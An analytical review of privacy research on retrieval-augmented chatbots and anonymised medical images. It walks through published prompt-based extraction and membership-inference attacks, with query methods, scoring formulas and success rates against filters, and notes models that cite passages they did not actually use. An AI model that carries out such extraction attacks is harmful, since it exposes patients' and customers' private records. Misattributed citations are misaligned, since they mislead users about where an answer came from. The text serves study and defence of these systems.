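Anonymisation obscures the signs of some diseases more than others. Paul and colleagues trained a disease classifier on anonymised X-rays and tested it on real ones. Its average AUC over 14 findings was only 0.012 lower than with X-rays that had been encoded and redrawn without anonymisation. For emphysema, which shows up as a faint change in texture, the drop was 0.034. Their test measures how well a whole collection trains a classifier, but a doctor looks at only three or four exemplars, so an error in one of them doesn't average out.

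### Real images behind access controls

A hospital could instead show the real scan and control who sees it. Its doctors already have a duty of confidentiality, and some may be allowed to open the earlier patient's file. Anonymisation also protects poorly against people with access to the archive. Paul and colleagues used simple measures of image similarity, without a trained recogniser, to find the exact source of 35% of the X-rays anonymised with *LAPIS* and 22% of those altered by PriCheXy-Net. Recognising patients from scans can also be a safety tool inside a hospital. Ueda, Ogawa and Ishida (2024), in *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images*, use it to reconnect CT scans with patient details that were lost or wrongly assigned.

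Rui Santos and colleagues argue in a commentary, reported in AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes*, that linking such an image to a patient is unlikely "without deliberate intent and substantial auxiliary data". Hospital staff have that data, so protecting patients depends on deterring misuse, for example by logging every similar case a doctor opens. The hospital can also limit searches to staff who need them and reject searches that use scans from anyone who isn't a current patient. With these controls, a real image is probably the better choice for diagnosis, since the doctor sees unaltered evidence and the earlier patient faces little added risk.

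The argument no longer holds once the image leaves the hospital, whether on a teaching slide, in a patient's copy of the explanation or through a system shared with other hospitals. The people who receive it may have no duty to the earlier patient, and the hospital cannot recall the image when someone builds software that is better at recognising patients.

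## Recovering private records from retrieval-augmented chatbots

Someone who asks a bank's chatbot a question needs only a written answer, whereas a radiologist may need to see an earlier patient's scan. A bank that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can leave its letters and case notes out of the answer, but it still places them in the language model's prompt, and users can sometimes get the model to repeat them.

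### How a document gets into the answer

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, describe the usual stages:

1. **Indexing.** The bank splits its documents into passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, as an encoder does with scans, and a database stores the vectors. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
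2. **Retrieval.** When a customer asks a question q, the embedding model turns it into a vector too. The database returns the k passages whose vectors are nearest, R(q, D), where D is the whole store.
3. **Augmentation.** A program joins these passages and the question into one prompt.
4. **Generation.** The language model M writes the answer a from that prompt:

a = M(R(q, D) ‖ q)

The sign ‖ means that one text follows the other.

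The model can repeat a letter it was never trained on because the letter is part of its input. It also has to copy from retrieved documents to answer some questions correctly, such as when a customer asks for an interest rate. The model receives the retrieved passages, the bank's instructions and the customer's question as one text, so it may follow an instruction in the question instead of the bank's.

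### Looking up the next word

The first privacy study of language models with a datastore concerned an older design. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, examined kNN-LMs, which look up single words instead of whole documents. For every position in a private text, the datastore holds a vector for the words so far and the word that came next. To continue a user's text x, the system finds the k stored contexts most similar to x and gives each possible next word y a score:

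p_kNN(y | x) ∝ Σ exp(−d(cᵢ, x) / t)

The sum runs over the neighbours cᵢ that y followed, d is the distance between vectors, and t controls how much closeness counts. The system then mixes this with the language model's own prediction:

p(y | x) = λ p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y | x)

If a stored email contains someone's phone number, a user who types words similar to those in the email makes the chatbot more likely to output the number's first digits, and outputting those digits makes it more likely to output the next ones.

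Huang and colleagues used about 500,000 Enron emails as the private text and GPT-2 as the model. They generated many continuations, ranked them by how likely they were to be memorised, and counted real contact details among the top 1,000 and recognisable passages among the top 5,000. Perplexity in the table measures how badly a system predicts new emails, so lower is better.

| | Perplexity | Contact details | Passages |
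|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 30.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Model fine-tuned on the emails | 20.6 | 28 | 620 |
| Public model with email datastore | 18.4 | 35 | 591 |
| Fine-tuned model with email datastore | 16.1 | 54 | 656 |

The researchers conclude that a private datastore leaks more than fine-tuning does. The evidence for this is weak when a developer uses only one of the two, because the datastore leaked seven more contact details than fine-tuning did but 29 fewer passages. The increase in leakage is clearer when a developer uses both.

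Replacing the contact details with dummy text before fine-tuning and indexing reduced leaks to zero and raised perplexity only from 16.1 to 16.5. But 22 details still leaked when the part of the model that reads the user's text had been trained on the original emails, so cleaning the document store doesn't protect details the model has already memorised.

### The first extraction studies

Two studies from February 2024 tested attacks on the RAG design that chatbots use. In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built one document store from 200,000 doctor-patient conversations on the website HealthCareMagic and another from the Enron emails. The first part of each attack query steered the search towards certain documents, and the second told the model to reproduce whatever the search returned. The first part was random text from the web in the untargeted version, while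 in the targeted version it named a disease or used words that often come before a contact detail.

The table shows how many of 250 queries made the model copy at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words) from the store. The last column counts conversations about the chosen disease or, for the emails, contact details.

| Store and model | Untargeted queries that worked | Targeted queries that worked | Targeted items obtained |
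|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama 2 7B | 107 (43%) | 118 (47%) | 89 |
| Medical, Llama 2 13B | 96 (38%) | 54 (22%) | 41 |
| Medical, GPT-3.5 | 115 (46%) | 183 (73%) | 148 |
| Emails, Llama 2 7B | 54 (22%) | 46 (18%) | 107 |
| Emails, Llama 2 13B | 95 (38%) | 117 (47%) | 256 |
| Emails, GPT-3.5 | 116 (46%) | 129 (52%) | 205 |

The percentages are shares of queries, so they don't measure how much of the store leaked. In the most successful medical test, 250 queries yielded 195 different excerpts from a store of 200,000 conversations, or about 0.1%. A leak of that size is small for the company, but it still matters to the patients in those excerpts.

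Both stores were public datasets, so the models could have been trained on them. To rule this out, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (*Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, 2024) filled a store with 1,165 Wikipedia articles created after 1 November 2023. They sent ten open models 230 old trivia questions, each with an instruction to copy the retrieved text. They scored the copying with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order and reaches 100 for identical texts. Scores ranged from 46 to 99 across the ten models, and Llama 2 scored 80, 84 and 90 at its three sizes.

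The same study has the best evidence on why models copy text on request. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, raised the score by an average of 66 points across four models. Models therefore copy on request largely because of their ability to follow instructions, which also makes them useful as chatbots.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues also attacked 25 custom versions of ChatGPT that members of the public had built around their own files. All 25 leaked text from those files within two queries. With 100 queries, the researchers recovered 41% of a 77,000-word book (about 32,000 words) from one chatbot and 3% of a 1,569,000-word collection (about 47,000 words) from another. An attacker gets a few hundred words per query, so the same number of queries can recover nearly all of a small collection but only a small share of a large one. These tests date from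 March 2024, and OpenAI has replaced its models several times since.

### Choosing the next query

Random queries waste effort because many return passages the attacker already has. Later attacks choose each query using earlier answers, much as an attacker can walk through a graph of influential training records. *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) automated this process with a freely available language model and text encoder.

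The attacks differ in how they choose the next query. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), an attack called RAG-Thief uses a small language model to write text that might come before and after each passage it has obtained, then searches for that text. DGEA instead constructs a query whose vector is far from those of everything found so far. In November 2026, *SNAPRAG* described an attack that changes words in a passage it has already obtained until the result no longer resembles anything retrieved so far. Small changes find neighbouring passages, while larger ones reach other parts of the document store. *ALDEN* (2026) estimates how the documents are distributed and picks queries accordingly, but it needs a dedicated graphics processor to produce each query, and its tests included no defences.

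*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) tested six attacks under the same conditions on four document collections: medical conversations, Enron emails, Harry Potter and Pokémon. The figures below are the number of different passages an attack reached, as a share of all passages the search returned. The last column shows results with a defence that discards passages with low similarity to the query.

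| Attack | No defence | Similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DGEA | 61% | 24% |
| Random vectors | 57% | 29% |
| CopyBreak (distant jumps, then local rewriting) | 27% | 22% |
| IKEA (ordinary-looking questions) | 25% | 31% |
| Random tokens | 20% | 11% |
| Random text | 12% | 6% |

Without a defence, aiming at random points was almost as good as DGEA, the best adaptive method, and twice as good as the other two, CopyBreak and IKEA. DGEA performs well only if the attacker has the same embedding model as the service, and outsiders usually can't know which model the service uses. CopyBreak and IKEA work about as well with a different model.

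The table covers only what the search returned. An attacker also has to get the model to output that text, and attacks that explicitly told the model to copy it did this much better than IKEA. Commercial models copied more than open ones, which Qi, Sahu and colleagues attribute to commercial models following instructions better. The newest models in the benchmark date from 2024. Later models follow instructions better, but their developers have also had time to train them against such requests, so these rates are a poor guide to what a current chatbot would reveal.

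### Ordinary-looking questions

Requests to repeat hidden text are easy to spot, so *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduces IKEA, an attack that asks only questions a normal user might ask. IKEA lists concepts related to the chatbot's topic, such as healthcare, and turns each one into a question. It avoids concepts similar to those that earlier led to a refusal or an irrelevant answer. After a useful answer, it picks a new concept that is related to that answer but as different as possible from the last question.

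The tests used stores of 112,000 medical conversations, 26,000 questions and answers about Harry Potter, and 1,270 Pokémon entries, with 256 queries to each. The service screened queries for bad intent and suspicious words, and told the model to ignore malicious instructions. RAG-Thief and DGEA obtained nothing against these defenses. With Llama 3.1 8B as the model, IKEA's "extraction efficiency" was 88% on the medical store, 65% on Harry Potter and 56% on Pokémon.

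*Silent Leaks* reports in its introduction that the attack extracts over 91% of text chunks, but efficiency is the number of different passages retrieved divided by the most that the queries could have retrieved, not by the size of the store. With four passages per query, 256 queries can return at most 1,024. An efficiency of 88% on the medical conversations is therefore about 900 conversations, or 0.8% of the store. For Pokémon, an efficiency of 56% is about 45% of a much smaller store. The measure also counts a passage as extracted if the search found it and the model did not refuse to answer, even if nothing from the passage appeared in the answer. In the benchmark by Qi, Sahu and colleagues, the comparable figure for IKEA was only 25%, so the result depends heavily on how the service searches.

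Wang, Qu and colleagues separately measured how much private text reached the attacker. They asked the same model the same questions with and without its document store, then compared the answers with the stored documents on two measures, each with a maximum of 1.

| | Similarity in meaning: with store | Without store | Overlap in wording: with store | Without store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
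| Harry Potter | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Pokémon | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

Most of the similarity in meaning appears even without the store, because any competent answer about a disease resembles a doctor's answer about it. The store does add some similarity, and Wang, Qu and colleagues show that the extracted text helps another model answer questions. This supports their main concern, that a competitor could copy an expensive knowledge base. They did not count names, contact details or identifiable patients, so the study is much weaker evidence of a privacy leak than the 2024 experiments.

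An attacker can isolate the private part of a chatbot's answer by comparing the answer with one from a model that lacks the document store. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry* trains a classifier to do this and reports over 90% extraction accuracy when the store covers a single subject area.

### What retrieval does to memorised training data

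Zeng and colleagues also found that a model outputs less of its own training data when its prompt contains retrieved text. Retrieval can therefore protect people whose data the model was trained on, though not people whose data is in the store. They tested GPT-Neo, a small open model whose training data include the Enron emails. Without retrieval, 5,000 prompts extracted 245 email addresses from the training data. With a store of Wikipedia articles or medical conversations, they extracted two. With a store of emails from W3C, the web standards body, they extracted four addresses from the training data, plus 20 addresses and 65 phone numbers from the store.

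Those prompts were single questions, but people usually talk to a chatbot for several turns. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (November 2026), Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua ran ten-turn conversations with three larger models that had also been trained on the Enron emails. The store held Wikipedia text that contained none of the contact details. They counted a real address or number in the output only if it was missing from the model's input at that moment. Without this rule, 29% to 53% of the matches in their main experiment would have been copies of what the attacker had typed.

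| Contact details revealed per conversation | GPT-J 6B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval, earlier turns deleted | 0.51 | 1.68 | 1.87 |
| No retrieval, earlier turns kept | 0.91 | 1.77 | 1.57 |
| Retrieval, earlier turns deleted | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Retrieval, earlier turns kept | 0.64 | 1.09 | 1.16 |

Retrieval reduces the leak by 74% to 83% if the system discards each turn of the conversation, but by only 26% to 38% if it keeps the conversation, as most chatbots do. Keeping just the last turn leaked about as much as keeping everything, so shortening the history doesn't solve the problem. Deleting the history entirely would leave a chatbot unable to understand follow-up questions.

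Khaderi and colleagues also replaced the retrieved passages with random ones of the same length. With earlier turns deleted, the random passages gave 91% to 99.5% of the protection that the retrieved passages gave. Much of the benefit that Zeng and colleagues found may therefore come from having more text in the prompt, regardless of its content. Zeng and colleagues' test with random characters only partly fits this explanation. The characters reduced the 245 addresses to 62, but they took up just 50 tokens, probably fewer than the retrieved passages.

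The absolute risk in these conversations is modest. The models were not trained as chat assistants, and some hits may be lucky guesses, since many Enron addresses consist of a first and last name. Even after excluding addresses that someone could build from visible words, keeping the conversation multiplied the leak by 3.6 to 4.4. But only 18% to 28% of the new email addresses the models produced were real, and an attacker would have no list to check them against.

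### Permission and generation

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot about late fees, and the search returns a letter in which someone else explains that she missed a payment because of cancer treatment. The customer doesn't have permission to read that letter, so the system's mistake was retrieving it.

Now suppose a caseworker who is allowed to read the letter uses the chatbot to draft a general notice about late fees, and the draft mentions the woman's cancer. The retrieval was legitimate, but the chatbot should have left her out of the notice, so the failure was in generation. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a medical assistant answers a general question about the side effects of radiation therapy with details of an identifiable patient. If the person asking was not allowed to see that patient's records, permission failed there too.

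The bank can prevent permission failures by checking the user's rights before the search, so that the letter never enters the prompt and no instruction or question can extract it. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing company AI systems, recommends checking the user's role, customer relationship and purpose, as well as the document's classification, and logging each decision. If the store links documents in a graph, a search can start from a permitted document and follow a link to a forbidden one. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a defence that checks the user's rights at every step of the search.

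Many systems were built without such checks. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), early versions of several vector databases did not require a password. The vectors need protection as well, because researchers have shown that most of a text can be reconstructed from its vector, which means that access to the database can expose the documents.

Some developers let a language model decide who may see which documents, which saves them from labelling each one. *ARBITER* (2025) tested this with invented roles and reached 85% accuracy. That is far too low for medical or financial files if the errors give people access they shouldn't have. A fixed list of permitted readers avoids these errors, but someone has to keep it up to date.

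In the extraction experiments described above, every user could search the whole document store, so the extraction rates apply to a bank that gives users the same access. At a bank with working permissions, an outsider could extract only documents they were already allowed to read.

Permissions don't help, however, when a service is meant to draw on other people's records. A medical chatbot that answers from past patients' cases has to retrieve documents that its users are not allowed to read, so any protection has to come from limiting what the model writes or what the document store contains.

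### Filters, summaries and thresholds

In both *Silent Leaks* and the 2026 benchmark, screening queries works well against explicit requests to copy but poorly against ordinary-looking questions. A service can also block answers that overlap heavily with a retrieved document. In *Silent Leaks*, this reduced DGEA's efficiency on the medical store from 41% to 4%, but IKEA's paraphrases still passed the filter. Such a filter would probably also miss a phone number, which is too short to create much overlap.

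Another approach is to have a second model summarise each retrieved passage, keeping only what is relevant to the question. Zeng and colleagues found that this halved the leak from untargeted queries if the summary could use new wording. It did little against targeted queries, because a summary of what is relevant to a request for a phone number includes the number. Slightly more contact details leaked from the emails than without summarising. Putting the retrieved passages in a better order, which many services already do, had almost no effect.

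Similarity thresholds can block many attack queries because those queries resemble no document in particular. In the benchmark by Qi, Sahu and colleagues, a threshold of 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1 removed much of what DGEA and the random attacks retrieved, but IKEA and CopyBreak lost less because their queries read like real ones. (IKEA's figure in the table rises from 25% to 31%, but it may not have found more documents, since the threshold also shrinks the total used to calculate the percentage.) At 0.5 or above, nearly every attack failed, but the search also missed many documents that honest users needed.

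Wang, Qu and colleagues tried defending against the IKEA attack by replacing some of the retrieved passages with irrelevant ones. Replacing a tenth of them cut the attack's efficiency on the Pokémon store from 61% to 13%, but the chatbot's score on multiple-choice questions fell from 94% to zero. Since blind guessing would get some of those right, the model had probably stopped answering, and the test doesn't show how much a milder version would lower the score. A later section covers retrieval with differential privacy.

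### Replacing the documents with synthetic ones

If the model needs to use private cases but must not repeat them, the service can rewrite the cases first. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data*, do this in two stages. In the first, a language model identifies the important attributes in a collection, such as symptoms and treatment, extracts them from each document and writes a new document from them. In the second, one model compares the new document with the original and flags any private information, and another rewrites it until the first flags nothing more. The service does this once, in advance, and then retrieves only the synthetic versions.

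The table shows how many private items 250 targeted queries obtained from two document stores. One store held medical conversations, and the other held Wikipedia passages to which the researchers had added contact details from the Enron emails.

| Store and model | Original | Paraphrased | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia with contact details, Llama 3 8B | 25 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
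| Wikipedia with contact details, GPT-3.5 | 167 | 28 | 3 | 0 |
| Medical, Llama 3 8B | 7 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Medical, GPT-3.5 | 75 | 42 | 12 | 0 |

Simple paraphrasing left many items exposed and made the leakage worse in one test. The full method left none exposed, though seven queries still got GPT-3.5 to repeat some text from the Wikipedia store.

It is less clear that the synthetic documents remain useful. On medical questions, the chatbot's answers had a ROUGE-L score (here from 0 to 1) of 0.077 without any store, 0.079 with the original store and 0.094 with the synthetic one. The original conversations hardly helped, so this test can't show whether the rewriting preserved what was valuable in them. The Wikipedia store did help, raising the score on one set of questions from 0.014 to 0.032. The synthetic version did equally well on that set, but somewhat worse than the original on two of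 the other three. However, the contact details in that store had nothing to do with the questions, so removing them took away nothing needed to answer them. In a real medical record, an unusual combination of illnesses may be what makes the record helpful to another patient, but it may also be enough for someone to recognise the patient it describes.

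## Finding out whether a document is in a retrieval store, and what source citations add

A bank's chatbot can reveal that a letter is in its retrieval store even if it never repeats the letter's text. In most published membership attacks on retrieval stores, the attacker already has a document's text and only wants to know whether the store currently contains it.

The harm comes from what a document's presence in the store implies. If a man has a copy of his ex-wife's referral letter and finds that it is in the store behind a psychiatric clinic's chatbot, he knows that she went there. If a manager sees an employee's draft complaint about him on a shared drive and then finds that it is in the personnel department's store, the employee evidently submitted it. A competitor with a leaked memo of doubtful origin can confirm that it is genuine by finding it in the company's store.

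People whose data may be in the store can also use the same test, for instance a customer who wants to know whether the bank deleted a letter. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, cites a demonstration where Copilot for Microsoft 365 exposed content from a supposedly deleted confidential document.

### Questions that only the document answers

In the crudest attack, the attacker pastes in some text and asks the chatbot whether that text appears in its context. In S²MIA, the attacker submits the first half of a document and measures how closely the answer resembles the original. In MBA, the attacker blanks out words in the document and asks the chatbot to fill them in. These requests look odd, so a service can filter them out.

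Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed the Interrogation Attack to look like ordinary use. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes a one-sentence description of the document, with enough keywords for the search to find it.
2. GPT-4o also writes 30 yes/no questions about details in the document.
3. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the document and records the right answers.
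4. The attacker sends each question to the chatbot with the description in front and asks for "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

For a complaint to the bank, a query might say that it concerns a card blocked during a business trip to Lisbon, then ask whether the customer phoned twice before visiting a branch. The document's score is

S = (1/n) Σ (correctᵢ − λ · unknownᵢ)

where n is the number of questions, correctᵢ is 1 if the chatbot gets question i right, and unknownᵢ is 1 if it can't answer. The penalty λ is there because "I don't know" is stronger evidence of absence than a wrong answer. Take λ = 0.5. If the chatbot gets 24 answers right and doesn't know three, the score is (24 − 1.5)/30 = 0.75. If it gets seven right and doesn't know 20, the score is −0.1. The attacker sets the threshold using similar documents that are known not to be in the store.

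Naseh and colleagues checked how often two filters flagged each attack's queries. One was GPT-4o, instructed to look for attempts to probe hidden text, and the other was Lakera Guard, a commercial product.

| Attack | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by Lakera |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100% | 16% |
| S²MIA | 63% | 7% |
| MBA | 93% | 97% |
| Interrogation Attack | 1.2% | 5% |

Lakera flagged about 13% of real patients' questions from a medical chatbot dataset, a higher share than it flagged of the attack's queries.

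The main experiment used three collections of scientific and medical abstracts, with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each. The service reworded every query before searching, as many real systems do. The table shows the share of members that the Interrogation Attack and MBA, the best earlier attack, found at a 1% false positive rate.

| Interrogation Attack / MBA | Phi-4 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Command R 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
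|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 90% / 27% | 51% / 37% | 83% / 14% | 62% / 16% |
| TREC-COVID | 52% / 29% | 29% / 48% | 30% / 24% | 26% / 25% |
| SCIDOCS (science) | 89% / 59% | 67% / 80% | 91% / 44% | 76% / 40% |

Naseh and colleagues report that the Interrogation Attack is twice as effective as earlier attacks. The 12 ratios in the table average roughly two, but they range from 0.6 to almost 6. Averaged over all settings, the Interrogation Attack finds 62% of members and MBA finds 37%. MBA does better on two of the three collections with Llama. When the service did not reword queries, MBA found 75% to 99% of members with Llama, while the Interrogation Attack found 33% to 78%. The Interrogation Attack's main advantage is that it still works on a service that filters and rewords queries.

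Testing a document costs about $0.017 at January 2025 prices, mostly for writing the questions. Testing 10,000 documents would cost about $170, plus whatever the service charges for 300,000 queries.

### When the model already knows the answer

The score does not account for what the language model would know without the store. Llama 3.1 correctly answered 23 of the 30 questions about one absent medical abstract with no documents, so the attack would probably have classified it as a member. A similar document in the store can also supply the answers.

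Abstracts of published research are a hard test in this respect because a model may have been trained on them. Its training data is unlikely to include whether a particular customer phoned the bank twice, so an attack on private letters should produce fewer false positives of this sort. However, Naseh and colleagues note that a document of two or three lines contains too little for 30 useful questions, and that generic documents are hard to tell apart. A long, detailed complaint would therefore be vulnerable to this attack, but a routine request to change an address would be fairly safe.

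### Attacks from 2026

*Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the 30 yes/no questions with five open ones. The attack, MEntA, splits each answer into sentences and uses a second model to judge whether the target document implies any of them. For each question, the score rises by one if the document supports at least one sentence and falls by one if the chatbot says it doesn't know. Similarity would be a poorer measure because an answer can cover the same topic as a document without containing anything from it.

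MEntA identified 31% to 91% of the documents that were in the store, at a 1% false positive rate. Its queries contain a summary of the document being tested, so the chatbot might have been echoing that summary. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by switching retrieval off. The AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing, so the signal comes from the store.

Their comparison with the Interrogation Attack is less fair. They also limited it to five questions, and at a 1% false positive rate it found no members in 11 of 12 settings, which they call a critical failure. But five yes/no questions allow only a few scores. If more than 1% of absent documents reach the top score by chance, no threshold can detect members while keeping the false positive rate to 1%. The result shows that yes/no questions need a larger budget, which Naseh and colleagues had already found.

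*E-MIA* (Guan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and makes the questions harder. It gives the chatbot an exam of 28 fill-in-the-blank, single-choice, multiple-choice and true-or-false items. The items ask about details that are difficult to guess, such as doses, dates and exact definitions, and a simple program marks the answers. On the same three collections, with two of the four language models replaced by others, the exam found between 91% and 99.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Its accuracy stayed at 98.8% when the service reworded both questions and answers, and three guardrail models let through at least 99.7% of its queries. Those guardrails look for malicious instructions, though, and an employee reading the logs of the bank's chatbot might well notice that someone had asked 28 questions about one complaint.

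The exam met the standard that Jebreel and colleagues set for a serious threat, which is 95% precision when one candidate in ten is a member, in nine of 12 settings. At a 0.5% false positive rate, an attack has to find about 86% of members to meet that standard. The exact figures are uncertain because each test had 1,000 non-members, so 0.5% is only five documents. Even so, none of the attacks on generated counterfactuals came close to the standard.

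### Hiding the document that a question is about

Naseh and colleagues argue that a defence would have to make the chatbot either answer badly about documents in its store or answer well about documents outside it. The first would make the chatbot less useful, and the second would mean it hardly needs the store.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, try to limit the damage to suspicious queries. An ordinary question is moderately similar to many documents, while an attack query is usually very similar to one. Their method, Mirabel, measures a query's similarity to all n documents, sets the highest value aside, and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rest. It then flags the query if the highest similarity exceeds

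τ = μ + σ√(2 ln n) + cσ/√(2 ln n)

The first two terms approximate the highest similarity that chance alone would produce among n documents. The third adds a margin set by c, which is 2.97 if about 5% of harmless queries are allowed to exceed the threshold. In a store of 10,000 documents with a mean similarity of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold is about 0.55. When a query exceeds it, the system hides the closest document and answers from the others, so the attacker gets much the same reply whether or not the document is in the store.

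This cut the Interrogation Attack's accuracy from about 85% to 53%, where guessing scores 50%. The chatbot's score on one set of general-knowledge questions fell only from 73% to 70%.

Nguyen and colleagues found that Mirabel disrupted ordinary use much more. On the medical and scientific collections, it flagged 52% to 88% of harmless queries, far more than the intended 5%. They compare this to blocking most of a service's users, which overstates the harm, because Mirabel hides one document and still answers. The results probably differ because the studies used different kinds of questions. Several Wikipedia passages can answer a general-knowledge question, so losing one matters little. But a caseworker who asks about a particular complaint needs that complaint, which is the document Mirabel would hide.

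Another defence turns retrieved documents into short statements of the form "entity, relation, entity" before the model reads them. *DCMI* (2025), which presents an attack that compares the replies to a query and a slightly altered copy of it, tested this defence. It reduced the AUC of both that attack and the direct question to about 0.5. Attacks that ask about facts might be less affected, because the statements are meant to preserve the facts.

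Checking users' permissions before the search stops outsiders from using any of these attacks, so the attacks matter most for services that use the same private records to answer everyone.

### When the chatbot names its sources

Many chatbots list the documents behind an answer so that users can check it. Someone who sees the complaint in that list doesn't need an exam, score or threshold to know that the bank has it.

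Experiments by Naseh and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much source lists would help an attacker. With queries reworded, the search returned the target document among its three results for 93% to 99% of their questions, depending on the collection and search model. If the service had listed all three results under recognisable titles, one question would usually have confirmed that a document was in the store, with almost no false positives. Without a list, 30 questions per document identified between 26% and 91% of stored documents at a 1% false positive rate. Services that cite only some of what they retrieve would reveal less.

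Citations also let a user discover that a document is in the store without already having a copy. A customer who asks about late fees may see a letter titled "Hardship request, M. Peeters, cancer treatment" among the sources, and so learn a person's name and illness without trying to.

How much a citation discloses depends on its form:

| What the user sees | What it discloses | Who learns it |
|---|---|---|
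| Title | That the document exists, and any name, date or subject in the title | Everyone who sees the answer |
| Link | Any details in the web address, and the whole document if the link opens | Everyone sees the address, but only people with access can read the document |
| Quoted passage | The exact words, including details the answer didn't need | Everyone who sees the answer |
| Paraphrase | The facts the model chose to use, with no proof of where they came from | Everyone who sees the answer, though they can't be sure of the source |

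If a citation links to a protected file, the "access denied" page can confirm that the file exists. Replacing names with case numbers helps, but if the same number appears under several answers, a reader can combine their details into a fuller description of one person.

Quotations have become more common as systems have improved. According to *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), early systems often cited a whole document or web address, which left users to search through irrelevant text, while later ones point to the specific passage. This gives users a better explanation, but the privacy risk to people in the document depends on how much the service quotes. In an example from *RAGLeak* (2026), a user asks for the dates of a golf championship, and the search returns an email that also contains several email addresses, a street address, and telephone, fax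 and mobile numbers. The ordinary answer gives only the dates. Quoting the one sentence with the dates would add little risk, but showing the whole retrieved passage would reveal the contact details.

*RAG Security and Privacy* defines verbatim leakage as any case in which sensitive text from the store appears word for word in the answer. By that definition, a service designed to quote its documents leaks whenever it quotes a sensitive passage, even if the user was not trying to extract it.

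*Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) reports that Allawati and colleagues used carefully worded prompts to find out whether a particular image was in a retrieval store, and that a successful attack could also reveal the image's stored metadata.

### Citations that don't reflect the answer's origin

A citation is weaker evidence that a document is in the store if the model made it up. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) distinguishes systems that retrieve documents before answering, those that answer first and then look for support, and those in which the model cites from memory. A citation from memory gives no evidence of what is in the store. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that even when a service has retrieved documents, the citation features of the large vendors it reviewed, including Anthropic and Google, rely on attributions that the model generates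 and nobody independently verifies.

A real citation can also point to a document that the model didn't use. *Cited but Unused* (2026) found that 1.2% to 15.7% of citable claims, depending on the model, did not come from the passage cited for them. The models added citations to claims they made from memory as readily as to claims they took from the passages. In such a case, the bank exposes a customer's letter to support a sentence the model would have written anyway. The reader gets a misleading explanation, and the citation still reveals that the letter is in the store.

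No published study appears to compare leakage from the same system with and without citations. Such a study would measure marginal leakage, as Oksuz and colleagues ask, by counting the additional documents and people that a reader can identify when citations are shown.

*Privacy Risks and Mitigations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026), a review, recommends requiring source citations as a safeguard, because they let people trace a sensitive answer to its origin and keep private data out of later answers. The operator gets that benefit even if customers never see the citations. The bank could log every retrieved document internally and show customers only sources that aren't about specific people, such as its lending rules.

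### OLMoTrace and public training data

OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does something similar for training data. It takes an answer from one of the institute's OLMo language models, finds stretches of text that appear word for word in the training data, and shows the documents that contain them. Unlike an influence score, a match does not show that the document affected the answer, because the model could have learned a common phrase from any of thousands of pages.

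The institute publishes the training data, so membership is already public, and anyone can download the documents and search them for a name. The tool makes this easier, and it can show an old forum post to someone who wasn't looking for it. Searching the data also lets people who deleted a post from the original website find out that a copy survives in the training data.

The same design would be far more dangerous with a private corpus. An attacker who knew only one distinctive sentence from a letter could ask the model to repeat it. If the letter was in the training data, the tool would find the match and display the text around it, which would confirm membership and reveal more of the letter. This would work even if the model had memorised nothing.

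### Example records placed in the prompt

Some services use few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before each question to show the model what to do. A bank that sorts incoming messages might include five earlier ones, each with the category a clerk gave it. If the examples never change, every prompt contains the same five customers' messages. If the service picks the most similar examples for each new message, any message in the pool can end up in the prompt, and submitting a copy of a customer's message is a good way to get it selected.

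*Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) presents two attacks on systems that retrieve the examples they put in a model's prompt. An earlier attack on examples in prompts, by Haonan Duan and colleagues, needed the model's probabilities, which many services don't reveal. The new attacks instead use the model's replies to queries built from the opening words of a text. One uses a second model to estimate how well the service's model predicts the text, and the other replaces that estimate with a weighted average. The attacker has only a paraphrase of the target, a harder test than most attacks on retrieval stores face, but the new attacks still beat three older ones in many cases.

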